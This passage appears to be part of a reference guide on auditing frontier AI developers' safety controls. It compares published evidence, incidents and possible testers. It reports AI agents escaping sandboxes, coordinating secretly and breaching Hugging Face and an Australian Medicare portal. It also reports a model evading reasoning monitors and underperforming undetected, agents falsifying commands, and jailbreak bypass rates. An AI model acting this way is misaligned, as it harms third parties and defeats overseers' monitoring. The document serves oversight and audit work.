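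OpenAI was more forthcoming about a weakness in its monitoring. Part of that monitoring reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial tests and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol did. Still, the company tested a control it relies on and published evidence that it can fail, which is more informative than another favourable percentage.

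OpenAI reports that, to protect model weights, it encrypts checkpoints (saved copies of a model) and has tightened isolation. The two posts describe no test of either measure, so they are level 1 evidence.

On release approval, OpenAI says it believes the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The statement has no named signatory. OpenAI also reports that a model must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally, but doesn't say how many models have passed or failed. The best sign that somebody can stop a release is a single case, in which OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks.

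According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its safety rules. An auditor checking the approval of Astra would first have to establish which version of the rules it was given under.

OpenAI (2026) published its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. The framework covers released models and extends to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model might get round human oversight. It describes an approach, as the law and the code do, so it is level 1 evidence.

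### Outside reviews that touched a safeguard

Outsiders often examine frontier models but less often test the models' safeguards. For example, when the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated Claude Mythos 5 for cyber risks in 2026, the model ran with its normal safeguards removed.

The institute has also tested safeguards directly. OpenAI reports that in May 2025 the institute began attacking its protections against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI did not tie this work to a single launch, so the institute could test safeguards that customers were already using. This comes closer to level 4 than any other evidence on either company's misuse safeguards. To reach level 4, the institute would also need to give a written conclusion about specific versions and have records showing that the safeguards had stayed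 on.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, which had access to some unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and criticised both the reasoning and the interpretation of test results. METR reviewed an argument and did not test a control, so its review doesn't raise the evidence level of any safeguard. It does show that a developer can give an outsider confidential material and still receive an unfavourable public verdict.

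The scope of such work is easy to overstate. In a later risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that a red-teaming exercise had covered only one component of its monitoring system. Before that clarification, readers might reasonably have assumed the result applied to the whole system.

### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

The table sets the two companies' published evidence side by side.

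| Control | What the company claims | Test reported | Who tested | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: misuse safeguards | Classifiers at least as robust as its first ones | 2025: a prototype withstood 3,000 hours of attack; a later version fell to a universal jailbreak | Anthropic, using invited outsiders and the public | 2 |
| Anthropic: same safeguards in daily use | Ran on models released since May 2025 | 2026: off for eleven months on contractor platforms; staff read 92 of 1,197 flagged transcripts | Anthropic | 3, failed |
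| Anthropic: weights | Several layers of access control | Controls listed | Nobody named | 1 |
| Anthropic: release approval | Two executives approve; yearly outside review of procedure | 2024: four shortfalls against the policy, one of them a late evaluation | Anthropic | 1 for approvals; at best 3 for the 2024 review |
| OpenAI: misuse safeguards | Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor | 91.5% of jailbreak requests refused, against 59%; number of requests not given | OpenAI | 2 |
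| OpenAI: biological safeguards | Outsiders attack them continuously | Red-teaming since May 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 2, and partly 4 |
| OpenAI: weights | Encrypted checkpoints and stricter isolation | Measures described | Nobody named | 1 |
| OpenAI: release approval | Safeguards sufficient under its framework | Release delayed for several weeks | Nobody named | 1 |

The two companies publish the least evidence for the controls that are easiest to test. Both have published results of jailbreak tests, although checking a year's release approvals would take far less work. One explanation is that researchers write most of these documents and find jailbreaks more interesting to study than late signatures on approvals. The companies may also be responding to reporters and customers, who usually want to know how a model performed.

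### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered public documents and sent the companies a questionnaire. A panel of seven specialists in AI research and governance then graded each company in each area. The published grades are averages.

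| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | F | D− | D | F | D |

Several of the panel's comments concern release approval. The panel found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. At OpenAI, it recommended removing the leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews risks. At xAI, it found no procedure linking a breach of a danger threshold to the decision to deploy. These criticisms concern how the approval process is designed, so dated signatures showing that it was followed would not resolve them.

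The panel credited Meta with bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, that cover catastrophic risks. It also told Meta to set up a way of auditing its safety framework. In the Grok 4 model card, updated in August 2025, xAI reported that in its own tests of misuse safeguards, its filter missed 3 per cent of restricted biology requests, and 20 per cent when testers added a prompt injection, which is text written to confuse the filter. These are level 2 results, and xAI has since replaced the model.

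A grade in the index can't be converted into an evidence level, because the panel judged policies, disclosures and published test results together, each member chose how to weight them, and the panel did not test any company's controls itself. A company that discloses little tends to score badly even if its controls are good. The panel had less information about xAI, the only one of the five companies in the table that did not return the questionnaire.

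The index is also dated. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the panel had not seen Anthropic's August disclosure about the contractor platforms or any of OpenAI's documents on Astra. Each reviewer's grades are confidential, so a reader can't tell whether all seven reviewers agreed on a C or a few strongly disagreed. The institute has a position on AI risk, though it published detailed grading sheets that let critics check the evidence.

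Even with those limits, the index is fairly good evidence that companies' stated commitments are an unreliable guide to their practice. The institute came to this view after comparing companies' statements with their conduct. The panel used public evidence and reached its view before the August disclosure showed how far off a company's own rating could be.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 42001 certificates cover

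Developers also hold reports and certificates that do rest on outside audits. OpenAI has a SOC 2 Type 2 report for its business products. Anthropic has SOC 2 reports too, and in January 2025 it announced that the certification firm Schellman had certified it under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 42001 was designed to establish whether a company's AI is safe, though a customer's compliance department might file these documents as evidence that it is.

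In a SOC 2 examination, an auditor assesses whether a company keeps unauthorised people out of the system described in the report, controls changes to it and responds to incidents. These criteria suit the protection of model weights fairly well. A Type 2 report could be level 4 evidence on who had access to the weights, but only if the system description includes the servers that store them. Developers generally show the full report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public usually can't check whether those servers are included.

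SOC 2 is poorly suited to assessing misuse safeguards. None of its criteria requires a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon. A developer could list its classifier among its controls and ask the accountant to test whether it ran on every request, but the accountant probably could not judge how well the classifier resists jailbreaks.

ISO 42001 is more relevant because it requires a certified company to have an AI policy, assess its systems' risks and effects, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct faults. The certifier checks that this management system exists and functions within the scope the company has chosen. The standard does not limit how many dangerous requests a filter may miss. An auditor might confirm that the developer has a process for testing its classifier without finding out whether the classifier works or whether the contractor platforms bypass it.

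An ISO 42001 certificate is usually level 2 evidence for catastrophic-risk controls, and only if its scope covers them. A company can also refer to the standard without holding a certificate. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes its approach as "informed" by standards including ISO 42001, which is a weaker claim than being certified.

State of AI's *Your AI Vendor Is Issuing Its Own SOC 2* (2026) criticises OpenAI's rating of Astra by comparing it with a SOC 2 audit. In SOC 2, outsiders write the criteria, an outside accountant applies them, and other accountants review that accountant's work. OpenAI wrote the framework, set the threshold, ran the tests and announced the result. The criticism is fair, but an outside examination would add most to OpenAI's separate claim that the safeguards are sufficient for release. A company has a strong reason to overrate its safeguards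 but little reason to exaggerate its product's dangers, since its customers would then face extra restrictions.

### Complaints that developers broke their own frameworks

The first prominent complaint under California's new law concerned the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cyber capability, and the group read the framework as requiring extra safeguards to keep a model at that level from deceiving or sabotaging its developer. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

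A tester could not settle that dispute by inspecting records, because the two sides roughly agreed on what OpenAI had done but disagreed about what it had promised. To prevent such disputes, auditors define what counts as a deviation before they start.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). Version 3.0 replaced this with a more conditional commitment to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

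Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and candidly accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally. The argument about competitors has some force, but it concerns whether the new policy is wiser, while the critics object that people had already acted on the old one.

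Amending a policy through its own procedure does not breach it, but the effect can be similar for anyone relying on the attestation. Anthropic was not alone, as the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic later also changed its danger threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people making them and now covers AI that could substitute for scarce human experts. In the August report, Anthropic wrote that its models might give relevant groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The company said the change tracks the real danger more closely. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and would like the bar for such changes to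 be much higher.

An employer would attract the same suspicion if it relaxed its deadline for closing accounts just as it began to miss the old one, even if the new deadline were more sensible. Anthropic does at least keep its old versions and a list of changes online, so readers can see what it altered and when.

### Why developers withhold test details

Anthropic's policy gives four reasons for redacting a Risk Report: legal obligations, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic cited commercial sensitivity and the danger of misuse as reasons for redactions in its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and, where it can, to explain it briefly. At least 200 employees see the full text.

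Developers have a good safety reason to withhold the details of a working jailbreak or a diagram of the systems around the model weights. Even an exact failure rate might help an attacker decide whether an attack is worth trying, although attackers can easily find that out for themselves.

The same reason does not apply to most of what an auditor would ask for, because publishing it would not help anyone build a weapon or steal a model. OpenAI could have stated how many jailbreak requests its 91.5 per cent figure was based on without revealing any of them. A developer could publish the dates a test covered, who ran it, how many hours they spent, how they chose the sample and how many deviations they found. It could report, for example, that it inspected all eight of a year's release approvals and found one late.

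Claims of commercial sensitivity are harder for outsiders to assess, because only the company knows what a competitor could learn. A company can also use them to withhold embarrassing facts. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of its August report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. One criticism in the review, which Anthropic published, was that the company had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, when it could have described the incident in general terms. The review was not independent, because Anthropic's own product wrote it, but Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

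## What the incidents of 2026 showed about controls thought to be working

Developers tend to publish more about a control after it has failed in public. In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described how their AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) had broken into other organisations' systems during internal tests. Australia's government disclosed another case in September. The accounts include dates, alerts and decisions to carry on. System cards mostly lack this kind of evidence about whether controls work in practice.

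In all these cases the agents ran without the full safeguards that customers' models have, as is usual in capability evaluations, so safety depended entirely on the surrounding controls.

### OpenAI's sandbox and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing several models on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct internet access. They were not allowed to contact each other and could install software only through an internal OpenAI service. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had escaped their sandboxes compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

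OpenAI had expected the sandbox to contain the agents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company "had tested and validated this sandbox", but that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the software service. This may well be true, since a competent test can miss an unknown flaw. But OpenAI gives no date, method or result for the test, so readers have to treat the claim as level 1 evidence.

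Before the breach, OpenAI also had several signs that its isolation was failing. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity brought down the software service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it.

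Staff's handling of the June alert would probably have passed an ordinary monitoring test, because they did review it. Their decision was the problem, so a useful test has to examine what staff decide as well as how quickly they respond.

OpenAI repaired the service on 5 and 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The repairs blocked the routes OpenAI knew about, and at least three early attempts to reach outside sites failed. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. An auditor would have treated the repaired service as a new control that needed its own test. OpenAI's reports describe the repairs but no attempt to check, before restarting, whether a capable agent could get round them.

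A second control, using other models to read agents' written reasoning, was already in place for many of OpenAI's training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not for these evaluations. A statement that OpenAI "monitors its agents' reasoning" would have been accurate for much of the company's work but wrong for these evaluations, which were among the riskiest.

### Anthropic's open test environment

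OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of 141,006 runs, a model had gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, had supplied the environments. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew the models had access.

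Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating every internet path before the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem sooner. This is close to admitting that nobody had done it, although Anthropic doesn't state whether anyone had made a simpler check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. For evaluations, it had generally run automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of transcripts.

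The July search also relied on an incomplete list of transcripts, a familiar problem in auditing. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that the search had left out, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is reassuring but not strong evidence that the search was complete. A search that missed 44 per cent of such incidents would still have a one in ten chance of finding all four, by the sampling formula used for leavers' accounts.

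### The Medicare statistics portal

In June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. It entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, describes the impact as "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

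The control that OpenAI was relying on here is harder to identify. The agent was supposed to use the internet, so isolation did not fail. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, describes an internal agent without the safeguards typical of public models. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", but in its reported statements it did not name a control that should have stopped the agent or mention testing one.

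The agent got past the portal's own controls. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Those failures are evidence about the Australian government's controls, not OpenAI's.

### Who found the failures

| Failure | First known occasion | What exposed it | Time until then | When the affected organisation heard |
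|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sandbox | 26 May | Security alert on 19 July | 54 days, though one team had seen signs in May | 20 July; Hugging Face had already found the intrusion |
| Anthropic's test environments, first three incidents | April | Transcript review, from 23 July | About three months | From 27 July |
| Anthropic's test environments, fourth incident | January | Further transcripts, in August | About seven months | Before Anthropic published its later assessment |
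| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI's review of past runs, by 12 August | At most 54 days | 10 September |

None of these discoveries came from a scheduled test of the control. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, but staff only connected it to Hugging Face the next day, when the two companies compared stolen credentials. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had disclosed its incident, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach during the review that followed the Hugging Face breach. Without that breach, the others might have stayed hidden much longer.

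Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents (Casar, 2026). That is a strong claim, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the Medicare breach might not have come to light if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency.

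OpenAI sent that email 29 days after it recorded the incident internally. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". It sent the email to a public mailbox for security tips, where staff noticed it the following afternoon. Kwon told the inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have shared partial information sooner.

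### What the developers changed

Both companies stopped some of their work, which delayed them and cost them money. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run when it published its report on 26 August. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of its review and later paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

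OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in every training run and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. An auditor could test the rule fairly easily by checking how soon after each severe alert responders made a decision and what evidence they based it on.

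OpenAI also plans to have its own models continuously attack its isolation. It writes that it is "not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once", because production systems change quickly and people introduce gaps by accident. Much of the work was still under way in August, so the plan is only level 1 evidence.

OpenAI ran some checks after the incident and estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence about the system's design, but the next incident will be a harder test, because this time OpenAI already knew what to look for.

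Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. The company asks partners who test models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision first, and to check that each task has a solution, since agents given impossible tasks tend to look for workarounds. Anthropic follows the same practices.

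Anthropic then tried several monitors on the first three incidents. It reports that the new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another new set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious incident because the model's writing led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this failure, which is also relevant to OpenAI because its repairs rely heavily on reading what models write. OpenAI's monitors also examine the agents' actions, which may make them harder to mislead.

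The companies were not always open about incidents. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents used a German wiki, only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. No such standard exists, which lets each company decide which failures to disclose.

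### How far the government comparison goes

Anthropic described an environment as sealed when it was open. This resembles the failure of New York's housing agency, which described programmes for testing its controls without evidence that the programmes were in place. The lack of filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, reported by The Next Web, is an even closer match because the company's published safety case included those filters.

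OpenAI's sandbox is more like a control that changed and wasn't adequately rechecked. The repaired service was new on 7 July, and the evidence that it worked covered only the known routes and a few failed attempts. The Medicare case fits neither type because it isn't clear that OpenAI had a control that should have stopped the agent.

New York's agency heads certified their compliance, and auditors could check agency records against those certifications. By contrast, there may have been no public certification of OpenAI's sandboxes or the test environments that Irregular built, so these incidents show that controls failed, but not necessarily that anyone made a false attestation. Both developers have since signed the White House accord, so a similar failure could now contradict a public commitment.

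New York's auditors knew that records were missing but not whether the controls had failed, whereas outsiders in these cases know that controls failed but not what records of earlier testing exist. Unlike most government controls, OpenAI's sandbox also had to contain hundreds of agents that were looking for a way out.

### What an incident can show about testing

An incident proves that a control failed at least once, but not that nobody had tested it, and it gives little evidence about the developer's other controls. Incidents are also a badly skewed sample, because the news never covers the runs in which isolation held.

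Anthropic's figures show how hard it is to get a failure rate from incidents. Six of 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500. But the control was supposed to keep the environment off the internet, so it failed in every run with an open connection, even if the model never used it. Anthropic's July report gives the number of runs in which a model could have obtained access, not the number in which the connection was open, so the control's failure rate could be far higher than one in 23,500.

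METR's review examined the agents' behaviour, so it doesn't fill the gap. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI's premises for six days in total. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs, and the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

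METR found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified some of the commands they appeared to have run, though only on a small scale. OpenAI states that no manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR did not check that statement, which is hard to reconcile with its own finding. Anyone using such logs to test these controls would first need to establish whether the agents could alter the logs.

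The reports do not answer most questions about earlier testing. OpenAI has not published when it validated the sandbox, whether the test included the software service, or whether it used a model as capable as the ones that escaped. Anthropic's accounts do not establish whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular tried to reach the internet from Irregular's environments between January and July. Casar asked Anthropic whether anybody had kept network logs of those environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. Any such logs could show how many runs had an open connection.

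## Who can test a developer's controls, from inside and outside

Someone would have to read those network logs. The people who set up the test environments could do it most easily because they know what a normal connection looks like, but they would be checking their own work. An outsider would have less reason to overlook a fault but would need the developer's permission to see the logs. Most arguments about who should test AI developers' controls involve this trade-off between access and independence.

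### The team that runs the control

The engineers who run a misuse classifier can see all its code and logs and can test it every day with little extra effort. They probably know its weak points better than anyone. But a bad result reflects on their own work, and the developer pays them and decides what to publish. New York's unit managers are in much the same position when they assess their own controls. A careful team can produce level 3 evidence this way, though outsiders can't easily tell whether a team was careful.

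Staff may also hesitate to discuss a failed control with outsiders. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed their account.

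### Internal auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors are employees who test other teams' controls and report to the board instead of to the managers they audit. Banks and listed companies commonly have them. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues described how a frontier developer could set up internal audit, partly to meet the EU code's requirement that someone assure the board about risk management. Their design involves choosing which controls to audit, who audits them, how often, and what the auditors may see. They have not tried it at a developer.

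The auditors could examine the model and its classifiers, the technical systems around them, or the decisions of managers and the board. Testing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger but can delay a release. Auditing the surrounding systems causes less delay and can show whether staff would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Reviewing decisions is the cheapest option but reveals the least about the technology. Covering all three is the most expensive, but one audit may catch a fault that another misses.

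A developer can hire its own auditors, pay an outside firm to do all the work, or combine the two. Its own auditors know the company and can see sensitive material without taking it off the premises. But outsiders may not trust them, and an auditor recruited from the safety team could be testing a control they helped design. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but the developer has to share its secrets more widely, and the firm may also want to sell consulting to the developer.

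Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive on the developer's staff who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The executive could keep the most sensitive material from the specialists, but they would then have to rely on the executive's account of it. A developer could later change how much audit work it outsources. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit work in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

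Yearly audits are normal for high-risk areas in other industries. They suit release approvals and board oversight but are too infrequent for classifiers. Auditing everything quarterly would take engineers away from safety work to answer questions and find documents. Gomez and colleagues would therefore reserve quarterly audits for the riskiest areas and for the months after a serious incident.

They also suggest automated checks that run continuously. Filters were missing on Anthropic's contractor platforms for eleven months, and a daily comparison of requests with classifier decisions would probably have exposed the gap within days. Somebody would have to audit the automated check too, since a faulty one could wrongly show no problems for months.

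The last choice is what the auditors may see, which limits what they can conclude. Policies and organisation charts show what the developer intends, and descriptions of its systems let an auditor judge whether a control would work. The auditor needs interviews, incident records, system logs and test results to learn whether the control did work. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, where auditors found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

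Some of the technical records auditors need are also the ones a thief would most want. Secure rooms, time limits and monitored sessions reduce the risk of theft. If a developer still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

The developer pays its internal auditors, and their reports normally go to the board, not the public. Their tests would be level 3 evidence, though more convincing than a team's test of its own control. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal auditors independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on their own, which is a reasonable worry at companies still run by their founders.

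### Accounting and certification firms

Accounting and certification firms know how to define a deviation, draw a sample and keep working papers, and they follow professional rules on conflicts of interest. With little new training, they could test release approvals, access to model weights and the review of alerts, but few of their staff could judge whether a red team had attacked a classifier competently. The developer pays the firm and agrees with it on the scope, and the public often learns only that a report or certificate exists.

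A newer service is meant to supply the missing skills. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes the SOC 2 criteria, and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) now offer SOC 2 examinations together with a certification called AIUC-1, which involves technical tests of AI agents. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) calls this a promising step and notes that the tests are repeated every quarter. Quarterly tests are frequent by accounting standards but too infrequent for a classifier that changes daily. Tests of customer-facing agents would also reveal little about the sandboxes where a developer evaluates unreleased models.

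### Technical evaluators

Organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, most of them small non-profits, specialise in testing AI models. Their staff can attack a safeguard or investigate whether a model is hiding its abilities, but developers have often asked them to test capabilities instead of controls. For example, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of GPT-5's abilities in areas such as hacking, deception and planning laboratory work.

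METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers, but it accepts free access and usage from them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It therefore depends on developers more for access than for money, but a developer that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back.

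In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The two companies have since carried out these pledges quite differently.

Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing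 the redacted content.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, is doing its work through Faculty, its AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

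Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that such a team would spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. Sampling partly answers this objection. Testers with a complete list of approvals or alerts don't have to read everything, though sampling doesn't help them attack every safeguard.

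On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. They receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as saved copies of models, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

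Much of the disagreement concerns contact with staff. OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

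Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer said somebody had switched off a monitor for a week in August. An auditor wouldn't rely on that remark alone either and would look for the logs. But if Apollo couldn't get the logs and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

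Giving outsiders more access carries a security risk. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key it used for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The incident supports OpenAI's decision to have assessors work in a secure environment on its premises, but it is a weaker reason to restrict whom they may interview.

### Government institutes

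Taxpayers fund government institutes, so the institutes don't risk losing fees if they report a failure. They may also be able to use secret information about threats. The UK's AI Security Institute has the skill to attack safeguards and has attacked OpenAI's. But an institute that relies on voluntary agreements can't require a developer to share its logs.

The US AI Safety Institute began with agreements, signed by OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, that gave it access to new models before and after release. In February 2025 the institute authorised Scale AI to test models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that developers could choose whether to share the results with government institutes. The planned tests covered capabilities in mathematics, reasoning and coding, not developers' controls. Scale AI's main business is supplying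 AI training data, so it could also have ended up testing a customer's model.

| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Who pays | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that runs the control | Full | Knows the control best | None | Developer | What the developer allows |
| Internal audit | Unrestricted in principle | Audit methods; may need specialists | Reports to the board | Developer | Normally reports only to the board |
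| Accounting or certification firm | Within the agreed scope | Sampling and records | Professional rules, but the client chooses the firm | Developer | Opinion or certificate; full report often confidential |
| METR at Anthropic | Like the company's own risk staff, with exceptions | Testing models and safeguards | No fees, but the developer chose it | Donors; developers give free usage | Findings, with redactions it may question |
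| Government institute | Usually by agreement | Varies; strong at the UK institute | Public body | Taxpayers | Depends on the agreement |

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These describe how deeply an outsider examined capabilities, controls or both, so they don't correspond to this reference's evidence levels. The cost estimates are very rough.

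| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the model reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
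| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of logs, incident records, full safety cases, staff in several departments | The developer followed its release procedure for this model | Faults outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any process or decision | The developer ran no large undisclosed training run | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
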